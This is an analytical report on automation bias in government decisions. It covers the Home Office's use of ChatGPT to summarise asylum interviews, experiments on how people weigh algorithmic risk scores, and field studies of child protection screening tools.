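Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. The estimate comes from a six-month investigation by the group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reaches the same figure by comparing the number of checks with the average monthly caseload, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote.

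Illingworth reports that 139 of 203 summaries passed those checks and 45, or 22%, failed. The other 19 are unaccounted for. Summaries that fail or raise concerns get a second review, which 30 of 56 failed. If all 56 came from the original 203, the confirmed failure rate is about 15%.

Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. The raw figures support this, but the two checks may not have measured the same thing. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. In the live checks, a summary fails if the specialist does not find it useful for getting to know the case, or scores it 2 or less for consistency. If specialists picked summaries that already looked doubtful, the failure rate would also overstate the problem. Even at 9%, an officer who uses the tool in 100 cases would get about nine bad summaries.

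### Why an omission is harder to catch

The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts. According to Illingworth, a low relevance score alone can't make a summary fail. A specialist who spots a serious gap could still call the summary not useful, but the marking scheme doesn't require it. This is a weakness, since omissions are the errors officers are least likely to discover for themselves.

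A fact missing from a summary is harder to catch than a wrong score or an invented statement, because it leaves nothing on the screen to doubt or search for. If a call about a slightly messy kitchen gets 20 out of 20, the number looks odd next to the allegation, and the screener has a reason to ask where it came from. An officer who doubts an invented statement can search the transcript for it.

Suppose a man tells his interviewer that he fled because he belonged to an opposition party. On page 37 of the transcript he mentions that the police had also been asking about his brother. The summary covers his party membership well, and everything in it is true, but it leaves out the brother. Months later he submits a letter about his brother's arrest. An officer who relies on the summary may think the man has added a new story to strengthen his claim, and count it against his credibility.

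In the pilot, the summaries did not include references showing where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left them out to keep the tool technically simpler, and some users said this limited the time they saved. References would let officers confirm what a summary contains much more quickly. They would not reveal that the brother had been left out, because an officer can only rule out omissions by reading the whole transcript, and the tool is meant to reduce that reading.

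Officers must still read all the evidence, and Norris told Parliament that quality checks assess whether they have considered every document. In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, because an officer may read all 50 pages with her attention already on the points in the summary and never ask what it left out.

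Illingworth doubts that officers can save 23 minutes and still read everything, since the pilot measured the saving in the time they spent on transcripts. The summary may have helped them read faster, as people often do when they know the outline of a story, and users in the pilot said that it refreshed their memory of the case. But the recorded times would look the same if officers had skipped pages. The 11 people interviewed after the second round said that summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people can't report the effect of a fact they never noticed.

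Reports from users are unlikely to fill the gap. Caseworkers can send complaints about summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven in four months, according to Illingworth. The asylum seeker is best placed to notice a missing fact but doesn't see the summary. The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish new evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

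The department's other asylum tool, Asylum Policy Search, avoids part of the problem. It answers officers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country and cites the official policy notes it draws on. In a separate pilot with 50 users and a comparison group of 30, it saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. An incomplete answer can still mislead an officer, but the policy notes are public, so a claimant's lawyer can find the missing passage without seeing what the tool wrote.

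Interview summaries could also be safer to use if officers read the transcript first, wrote down the facts that matter and only then opened the summary. They could use it to catch facts they had missed or to refresh their memory when they return to the case weeks later. This would save less time on the first reading. To find out whether the added safety justifies the extra time, the Home Office could take old cases with known key facts, remove one fact from some of the summaries, and count how many officers still find it under each order of work.

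## How deference is measured and what controlled experiments found

A test with altered summaries would measure how well officers correct a tool's errors. Agencies more often publish a much less informative figure, the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that officers reject.

The same override rate can improve or worsen an agency's decisions. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and officers override 50, a rate of 5%. If every override falls on a wrong recommendation, officers catch half the errors and the agency gets 950 cases right. If the overrides fall at random, officers catch about 5 errors and reject about 45 correct recommendations. The agency then gets about 860 cases right, fewer than the 900 it would have got by following the tool every time.

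A low override rate doesn't prove that officers are deferring to the tool. If the tool is wrong in only ten of 1,000 cases and officers override exactly those ten, their override rate is 1% and they have made no mistakes. An evaluator therefore has to count separately the wrong recommendations that officers follow and the right ones that they reject. Even these counts don't quite measure deference, since an officer might have made the same mistake without the tool.

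### Finding out what the officer would have done

The most direct method is to record the officer's judgment before showing her the score. The screener in the invented county could write down that she would close the report, then see the score of 17 and make her decision. If she changes her mind, the score is the likely reason. But this method can reduce the deference it is supposed to measure, because people may be less willing to change a judgment they have put in writing, and having to write it down may make them read more carefully.

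Researchers can also plant errors, as Skitka did in her simulated flying task, so that they know the right answer in advance. An agency can't responsibly send false scores to staff who are deciding live cases, so it has to use old or invented files. The errors need to be about as rare and as hard to spot as real ones, since an officer who sees one every few minutes will soon distrust all the scores.

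The county could avoid false scores altogether by showing scores for a randomly chosen half of its reports and hiding them for the rest. Any difference in decisions between the two halves that was larger than chance would come from the tool. This would measure the tool's average effect over many decisions but wouldn't identify the ones in which an officer deferred.

When an agency cannot randomize access to the tool, comparing cases on either side of a score threshold can provide some of the same evidence. Suppose screeners investigate 48% of reports that score 15 and 70% of those that score 16, the score at which closing a report requires a supervisor's approval. Families one point apart should be very similar, so the rule probably causes most of the jump. The comparison doesn't show how the tool affects decisions about families who score 5 or 20, for whom it may matter more or less.

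Most of these designs measure how far a tool changes decisions, but calling the change harmful requires knowing what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, points out that the right decision is often disputed, as when people disagree about what fair hiring means. It concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about questions of fact, such as whether a jail record belongs to a particular boy's father, but it is more convincing about judgments such as whether a family's troubles justify a visit.

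### The weight people give a score

When the tool and the person both give a number, researchers can measure influence more finely:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If a screener first estimates the risk at 30%, the tool estimates 70% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. The measure becomes unstable when her first estimate is close to the tool's. If the tool still estimates 70% but she starts at 68% and ends at 72%, the weight is 2, although she has moved only four points.

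Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, used a version of this formula with 554 members of the US public. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A randomly assigned group also saw a risk score. Green and Chen compared this group's estimates with the average estimate for the same defendant from participants who saw no score. They excluded defendants for whom that average and the score differed by less than five percentage points.

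The average weight was 0.61, so participants relied on the score somewhat more than on their own judgement. The score helped them. Among defendants who went on to cause no trouble, participants rated 17.7% at a risk of 50% or more without the score and 14.8% with it. The tool alone rated 10.1% that high, so participants would have made fewer of these errors on average by copying its answers. Participants who felt more confident tended to be less accurate.

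When the score was higher than their unaided estimates, participants gave it more weight for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, the weight was almost the same for both. The practical difference was small, as the higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. Participants also gave estimates above the score more often for Black defendants, apparently because they reacted to prior arrests and convictions that the tool had already counted.

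### Estimates and decisions

A more accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a better decision, because officials must weigh more than risk. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court must still decide whether that justifies jail. Defenders of risk scores usually argue that the scores improve the estimate without changing how officials weigh risk against other concerns.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested that defence with 2,140 members of the public. They accounted for how risky each participant thought a case was, which let them separate changes in that estimate from changes in how much risk the participant would accept. Seeing the scores changed both. In the pretrial task, participants who saw scores reacted more strongly to each increase in perceived risk, which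 increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a task about government home-improvement loans, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave 8.3% less aid.

This kind of influence would be hard to find in an agency's records. An officer might follow the tool no more often than before and overrule it for sensible reasons, yet give less thought to how a refusal would harm the applicant. The policy could then become stricter in practice without anyone having decided that it should.

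These participants were not officials, but Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The experiment couldn't show whether the score had changed the judges' risk estimates or their priorities.

### Is an algorithm more persuasive than a human expert?

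Any advice may influence people, so some researchers ask whether advice is more persuasive when it comes from a computer. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments on this question in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants.

Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. The two sources always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had. The table shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

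| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could easily have been due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm less than they followed the experts, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think that the scandal, rather than a general dislike of algorithms, explains the result.

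The experiment tested whether people obey a computer more than a human adviser, and found no automation bias in that sense. This does not show that people resist bad advice. Participants also read that the score had proved 95% accurate. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to follow the score, so the large majority who preferred the written evaluation may have been mistaken. The experiment had no right answer against which to check their choices.

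*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, using advice that was known to be right or wrong. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but did not seem readier to accept good advice. An agency that trains officers only to be sceptical could therefore make them less likely to follow bad advice without making them less likely to reject good advice, which may be the more common error.

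### Advice that fits what people already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow scores more when they match a stereotype. For half of the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a common Moroccan surname. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had this surname, compared with 8.6% when her name was typically Dutch.

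The gap is weak evidence that the name had an effect. If it had none, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. The result passes only on a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. That test is legitimate because the researchers registered their prediction in advance. Most of the gap came from people who thought human experts had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%.

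By contrast, civil servants dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often, by 5.0% to 8.3%. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, because a panel linked to the government had invited them. Since the survey took place during a national scandal about ethnic profiling, it is a poor guide to how the same people behave at other times.

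Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied professional judgement instead of stereotypes. They asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to cut off fleeing suspects after a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. An imaginary AI system recommended one of two places on a map. In interviews beforehand, other officers had said that cash machine robbers nearly always escape by motorway, so the researchers counted a position near the motorway as matching professional judgement.

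Officers trusted recommendations meant to match their own judgment more than the others, with average trust of about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.7 to 5.0. Even contrary advice scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers trust only AI advice that confirms what they already thought. The main outcome was trust, which was only loosely related to whether officers followed the recommendation. The researchers also did not record each officer's own choice beforehand, so some officers may have disagreed with the location that was supposed to match their judgment.

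Preferring advice that fits one's own view can be reasonable. If experienced officers are usually right about escape routes, a recommendation that contradicts them is more likely to be wrong, and they should trust it less. This preference becomes a problem when the view is unreliable, as with a stereotype about Moroccan teachers.

### Overseers who knew the tool discriminated

Lawmakers often rely on human reviewers to stop a biased tool from causing discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this safeguard with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked these professionals to choose one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers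 against the clock or decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals could earn more money by choosing a better performer.

About a third of the participants chose on their own. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

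Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent. Those who chose without AI favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants didn't have to follow the AI very often for this to happen. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it, a pattern Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. An agency shouldn't treat frequent disagreement with a tool as protection against its biases, because in this experiment a weak but consistent influence over thousands of choices was enough to change which groups did well.

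The payment may explain why the warning failed, since participants who recognised the discrimination could still follow the generic AI in the hope of earning more. Some people in later interviews and workshops said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and many real overseers face a similar conflict. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for these tasks, but benefits officers have different duties from bankers and receive no bonus for choosing the applicant who is best at arithmetic.

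### Judging first, explanations and training

Agencies that keep a human reviewer could change how the reviewer uses the score. Green and Chen compared several such changes in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They recruited 1,156 people to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release and 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases.

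To measure accuracy, they gave each estimate a mark of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30% for a borrower who repays earns 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The tool had a higher average mark than people without it, and the table shows how much of that gap each arrangement closed:

| What participants did | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
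| Saw the case and the score together | 46% | 68% |
| Made an estimate, saw the score, then made a final estimate | 60% | 82% |
| Saw the case and the score, then learned the outcome after each estimate | 1% | 33% |

Making an estimate before seeing the score worked best in both tasks. Part of the benefit came from practice, because even these first estimates were better than those of people who never saw a score. Judging first also reduced racial differences in how participants departed from the score. Their departures were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones when they saw the case and the score together, but only 0.6 points higher when they judged first. Accuracy improved only modestly, with the average mark for defendants rising from 0.774 to 0.782. An agency would have to weigh that gain against the extra work for busy staff of judging every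 case twice.

Showing participants the outcomes was meant to train them, but it made their estimates worse. Each outcome was yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many participants began estimating risks of 0% or 100%. A borrower with a 20% risk of default will usually repay, and someone who sees the repayment may wrongly conclude that the risk was zero. Telling officers how groups of similar cases turned out might work better, but this experiment did not test it.

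Explanations of which facts had raised or lowered the score did not improve accuracy either, compared with showing the score alone. In the loans task, participants who saw explanations relied more on the score when it was more accurate, which is what explanations are supposed to achieve, but in the pretrial task they relied on it more when it was less accurate. Selten and colleagues also gave officers explanations, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, and found no clear effect on trust, though with 124 officers they could easily have missed a small one.

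Filling in the tool's estimate in advance made no clear difference to accuracy, whereas investigations jumped after Allegheny County introduced its "screen in" default. Participants in the experiment could change the estimate with one click, without asking a supervisor. The inconvenience of disagreeing may therefore matter more than having an answer already on the screen.

### Time pressure or prior belief?

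Two common explanations of deference are time pressure and a desire for confirmation. If time pressure is the cause, officers should follow more recommendations of every kind when they are rushed. If people mainly want confirmation, they should follow advice that matches their beliefs and reject the rest, even when they have plenty of time.

The Dutch, American and Joint Research Centre studies did not vary how long people had for each case, so they provide little evidence about time pressure. The nearest evidence is a randomised experiment on effort, described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a better opinion of AI also corrected fewer. This supports the worry that screens like IPIC's discourage rejections.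 But people may avoid extra work even when they have plenty of time, so the result doesn't show what effect a deadline would have.

Researchers have tested the role of prior belief more often, with mixed results. The police experiment supports such a role, at least for trust, as does the greater weight that Americans gave to high scores for Black defendants. The results for Dutch citizens offer weak support, and those for civil servants offer none. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. It therefore seems likely that people bring their prejudices to a decision with or without a tool, but it is much less certain that the tool strengthens them.

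Both explanations could be true, since a rushed officer may fall back on stereotypes. To test this, researchers could have officers record a first view of each file, then give them a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with a strict time limit on half the files. If the limit made officers follow more wrong recommendations only when these matched their first view, haste would be strengthening their existing beliefs. If officers followed more wrong recommendations whatever their first view, they would be deferring to the tool.

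### What short hypothetical cases can show

Vignettes, or short invented cases, are good for finding causes because researchers can change a surname and keep everything else the same, which never happens in a real office. Nobody loses a benefit if the advice is wrong, and researchers can test a screen before an agency buys it. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) notes that members of the public in such studies make predictions, not actual decisions, but that their behaviour can still reveal general patterns.

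It is harder to say whether the patterns carry over to officials. Green and Chen argue that people in their earlier experiments behaved much like judges who use risk scores in court, and that judges have many of the same biases as everyone else. They also cite research in which experts made worse use of algorithmic forecasts than laypeople did. The Dutch researchers avoided this problem by recruiting officials, but the civil servants and police officers in their studies knew they were being studied, had no supervisor to answer to, and had a few lines of text instead of a long file with gaps in it.

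These percentages are poor estimates of how often officers defer to algorithms at work. The 4.8% of civil servants who followed the algorithm did so in one unusual dilemma, where the contrary evidence appeared in the same table as the score. An officer with a real file may have to find that evidence herself, and if she searches less thoroughly, she will find less that contradicts the tool.

Experience with a tool could also change the results. Each participant in the Dutch school board experiments made a single decision and had no chance to learn whether the scores were reliable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference may grow as officials get used to tools that work well. A screener who has seen 2,000 sensible scores has good reason to trust the next one, and may no longer check it carefully enough to notice that it belongs to another family.

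## What child protection workers do with risk scores

Child protection has an unusually full set of field studies of officials who have used a tool for months or years. Researchers have examined what screeners in Allegheny County did when their scores were wrong, filmed team meetings in Colorado and run randomised trials with real families. Their findings range from fewer injured children to almost no effect, and one national study concludes that the tools made investigations worse.

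### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

Until February 2019, a software fault put false zeros into Allegheny County's model, so it could treat a father with three jail bookings as having none. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct entries if they opened the county's records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

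*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* draws on 11,802 referrals that screeners were free to close. The researchers had the scores recalculated from corrected data, so they knew what each screener should have seen. They looked first at referrals labelled "mandatory screen-in", which screeners could close only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals with this label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabelled referrals, so the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled referrals was slightly more than nine percentage points.

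Staff set aside some of the false alarms but still investigated more than half of them, compared with about 45% of referrals in general. The label probably caused some of those investigations, but nobody can say how many, since a family whose true score fell just short of the threshold might have needed one anyway.

Screeners avoided most of the omission errors that falsely low scores could have caused, but fewer of the commission errors from falsely high ones. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Families whose mandatory label was wrongly missing were about as likely to get a visit as they would have been with it, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

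Screeners may have decided on the basis of the call and the records, which were correct throughout, without noticing that any scores were wrong. A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families with high true scores. The fault therefore shows that the score did not stop screeners from using other evidence, which is reassuring, but it does not show that they could tell when a score was wrong.

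Screeners did take the tool into account. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the referrals that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of those that qualified, although the overall investigation rate stayed the same.

Investigators didn't see the scores, so their findings are a partial check on these decisions. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool was introduced to 21% afterward. But investigators could read the same family histories as the screeners, so both groups may have been reacting to a long file as much as to present danger.

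*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that screeners coped so well because they could still read the original records and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. It also warns that screeners hired later might not have the same skill.

### Screeners who never worked without the tool

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) looked for that difference in 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They divided the screeners into three groups. The 11 senior staff had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool launched and at least 300 after. The 16 junior staff had started after the launch. The other 49 were mostly temporary workers.

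Junior staff followed the scores more closely than senior staff did. Among referrals with similar allegations and similar children, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in a junior screener's chance of investigating, compared with 0.8 points for a senior screener. The difference is statistically significant but small. Temporary workers responded to the score about as much as senior staff did, which doesn't fit the idea that inexperience makes people rely on it. But this group was mixed and may have included people who knew the job well.

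Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners coped with the fault. For referrals without the mandatory label, senior staff were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when the same score was correct. For junior staff, the difference was about 15 points. But the junior screeners could ask for help from colleagues who had learned the job without scores. An office where nobody has ever worked without the tool might do worse.

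Following a score more closely is not necessarily a fault. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children were later harmed, so they couldn't tell whether senior staff were right to depart from the scores more often. Senior screeners also investigated a larger share of families than junior staff did at the same score, by about six percentage points at a typical score of 13. Supervisors said they sometimes gave harder cases to experienced screeners, which may explain part of the gap.

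### Team meetings in Douglas County

The Allegheny statistics record only screeners' decisions. The best source on what workers think of the scores is a set of transcripts from Douglas County, where caseworkers decide in teams. Eiermann and colleagues, who had no part in developing the tool, obtained recordings of 41 meetings soon after its introduction. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and the county randomly assigned which teams received the score.

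A team spent about 12 minutes on an average referral. Its members went through the family's history, read the new report and reached a provisional decision. A team with access to the tool looked at the score only after making that decision.

When the score matched their own judgment, caseworkers said it made sense and moved on to the next family. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that supported the team's decision. Teams usually looked for a flaw in the tool when the score contradicted their decision. Scores in the middle of the range meant little to them, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which would have made the 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

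Many of the caseworkers' objections were sound. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the score reflected old history that the agency had already investigated. Another noted that a child injured by her mother would have scored 1 if the family had no record, because the tool does not use the new allegation. Other objections were mistaken, such as those that assumed a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the tool does not use criminal records.

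This resembles selective adherence, except that the score did not change the decision. When a team had already decided to close a case and welcomed a low score, any harm came from extra confidence. A team that examines the tool's reasoning only when the tool disagrees with them will also remember it as right in cases where both were wrong in the same direction.

In two cases, the score led a team to act on a referral it would otherwise have closed. In one, a child had cuts that might have come from scratching, and the team took that uncertainty more seriously because the score was 16. In the other, a team had been ready to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation. Only some of the 207 referrals had a score on display, so the tool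 could not have influenced the decisions on all of them.

The tool was new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know what the scores meant. Staff who don't understand a tool have little reason to let its score override their considered view. The timing of the score mattered too, because a caseworker in Douglas County who wanted to act on it had to reopen a decision that the whole team had just made. In Green and Chen's experiments, people made better estimates when they judged a case before seeing the score, but they worked alone and had no colleagues to persuade.

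Eiermann and colleagues report that a larger randomised trial in the same county, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), found a slight increase in investigations of high-risk cases when teams had the score. The trial could not establish whether children were safer, which Grimon and Mills attribute to pandemic disruption and to the way the county assigned scores. The county randomised teams each day, so a family reported twice could have its score hidden the first time and shown the second.

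### Fewer injuries without following the scores

Grimon and Mills avoided that problem by randomising households in their own trial, which took place in one of Colorado's largest counties. If a family's score was hidden at the first report, it stayed hidden at every later one. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five read the new allegation aloud and could then consult the score before agreeing on a decision. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases in which they could see it.

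When scores were available, children later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child rather than 0.17. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Access to the tool also lowered Grimon and Mills' combined index of six kinds of hospital visit by 0.05 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than 5% of the time.

The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial but not the way of combining them, and a simple count of visits gives a weaker result. However, all six measures moved in the same direction. For 11% of the children in the group with access, the score happened to be temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up, and those children fared no better than the group whose scores were hidden. Overall, the trial provides good evidence of a benefit, although its size is uncertain.

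Surprisingly, teams with the score chose differently among families with similar scores, rather than investigating more families overall or shifting their investigations towards high scorers. Investigators, who didn't know the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whose referrals were closed by teams with the score also suffered somewhat less harm later.

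A risk score can help workers who don't follow it if it saves them time by summarising much of an untidy case history. A team can then spend its few minutes on what has changed since the last report, such as a new partner in the home or a parent who has stopped taking medication. Meeting notes offer some support for this explanation. Teams with the tool were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and they were also more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, including those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

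Word counts are indirect evidence of what people were thinking, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the score, whether it was high or low, may have worked partly as a reminder to consider the family's history. If so, a simple checklist might achieve some of the same benefit, but the trial had no checklist group for comparison.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

In the trial, staff with the tool did better than staff without it. It is harder to establish whether they also did better than the tool would have done alone. State law requires the agency to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's score, so Grimon and Mills couldn't let the tool decide. Instead, they used the children whose scores had been hidden from staff to calculate what might have happened if it had.

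They ranked these children by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30%, the same share as in reality. This produced four groups:

- Staff and the tool would both have investigated. The children's real outcomes apply.
- Neither would have investigated. The real outcomes apply here too.
- Staff investigated but the tool would not have. The calculation assumes that these children would have been just as well off without a visit, which favours the tool.
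- Staff did not investigate but the tool would have. Nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the calculation tries a range of values.

With realistic values for the benefit of a visit, staff who had the tool still did better than this generous version of the tool alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. A randomised trial therefore supports the claim that people with a tool can do better than people alone, but the evidence that they can do better than the tool alone is an uncertain calculation.

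The results on who would be investigated are firmer. Ranking by score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than staff chose without the tool. There was no sign that the extra visits would have reduced harm more than staff using the tool did.

Grimon and Mills also considered a rule that forces staff to investigate the highest scorers. Among children who scored 20 and whose referrals staff closed, later harm was far above average when staff couldn't see the scores and nearly average when they could, though the second estimate is imprecise. Staff with the tool were apparently already picking out the high scorers in most danger, so a compulsory rule would have added many visits for little gain. This argument applies to well-staffed teams and may not hold for a lone screener with calls waiting.

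Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) take a more favourable view of the tool alone in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They found that in another western county, ranking families by score would have predicted removals from home better than screening teams' decisions did. But the model was built to predict removals, whereas the teams were trying to decide whether the law allowed an investigation and whether one would help. For example, a child investigated last month may have a high risk of removal but gain nothing from a second investigation.

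### More placements in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors had the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more of them with services. Little changed for children at lower risk. The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

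Fewer later reports may mean that services helped families or that foster care removed children from danger. But a child in foster care is no longer at home for neighbours to report, so reports could fall somewhat even if the placement did the child no good. Services might increase reports, because they bring more professionals into the home, and those professionals have a duty to report what they see. In Grimon and Mills' trial, injuries fell while the number of new reports hardly changed. Evaluators who used only one of these measures could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether children were safer.

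The increase in placements is therefore the most important result to follow up. The extra placements may have protected children whom the agency would otherwise have overlooked, as the score's supporters hope. But if some of those children would have been safe at home, supervisors seriously harmed their families by acting on a prediction. Hospital records like those in Colorado would help to show whether the placements protected children.

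### Small effects that faded

Instead of running a trial, Haim and Vaithianathan compared teams that could see a risk score with teams that could not. The county they studied introduced the scoring tool in December 2021, but its case management system could display the score only in morning meetings, so afternoon teams did the same job without it. The study covers about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, one for each child on each referral.

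Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families. It also led them to give some of the families they screened in a less intrusive assessment instead of a formal investigation. Access had no clear effect on families with higher scores, and its other effects faded over time, even as staff consulted the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams may have internalized what they learned from the scores or stopped paying attention to them. The tool may also have become less accurate.

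The colours on the screen had some influence on decisions, separate from the scores themselves. Teams were more likely to investigate when a family's estimated risk was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red than when it fell just short. Other colour changes did not have this effect. This pattern fits the Douglas County transcripts, in which caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and gave little attention to the rest.

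The comparison between morning and afternoon is less reliable than it seems. To separate the tool's effect from other differences, the researchers needed to compare how much each session changed after the launch. They present this as their method, but they also write that unreliable time records prevented them from telling the sessions apart throughout the period and made this comparison impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams screened in 37%, although the average scores were the same. That gap is in the opposite direction to the effect they report. The two sessions also received different mixtures of callers and allegations, so something other than the tool must have influenced the teams' decisions. The study is stronger evidence that the effects were small than it is for any exact estimate of them.

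### The case that workers defer

Wu's working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025) makes the main argument that these tools do make staff defer. It uses national child protection records from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties that adopted a screening tool with counties that had not, before and after each adoption. After adoption, the substantiation rate (the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment) fell by about 15%. The number of investigations did not rise, and the average investigation took about seven days longer.

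Wu's explanation is that busy staff routinely accept the tool's recommendation and check exceptions instead of analysing cases, so they send investigators to the wrong families. The fall occurred only among reports from professionals such as teachers and doctors, which are usually the most reliable. *Routinized Deference* takes this as a sign that tools cause staff to misjudge reports they used to judge well.

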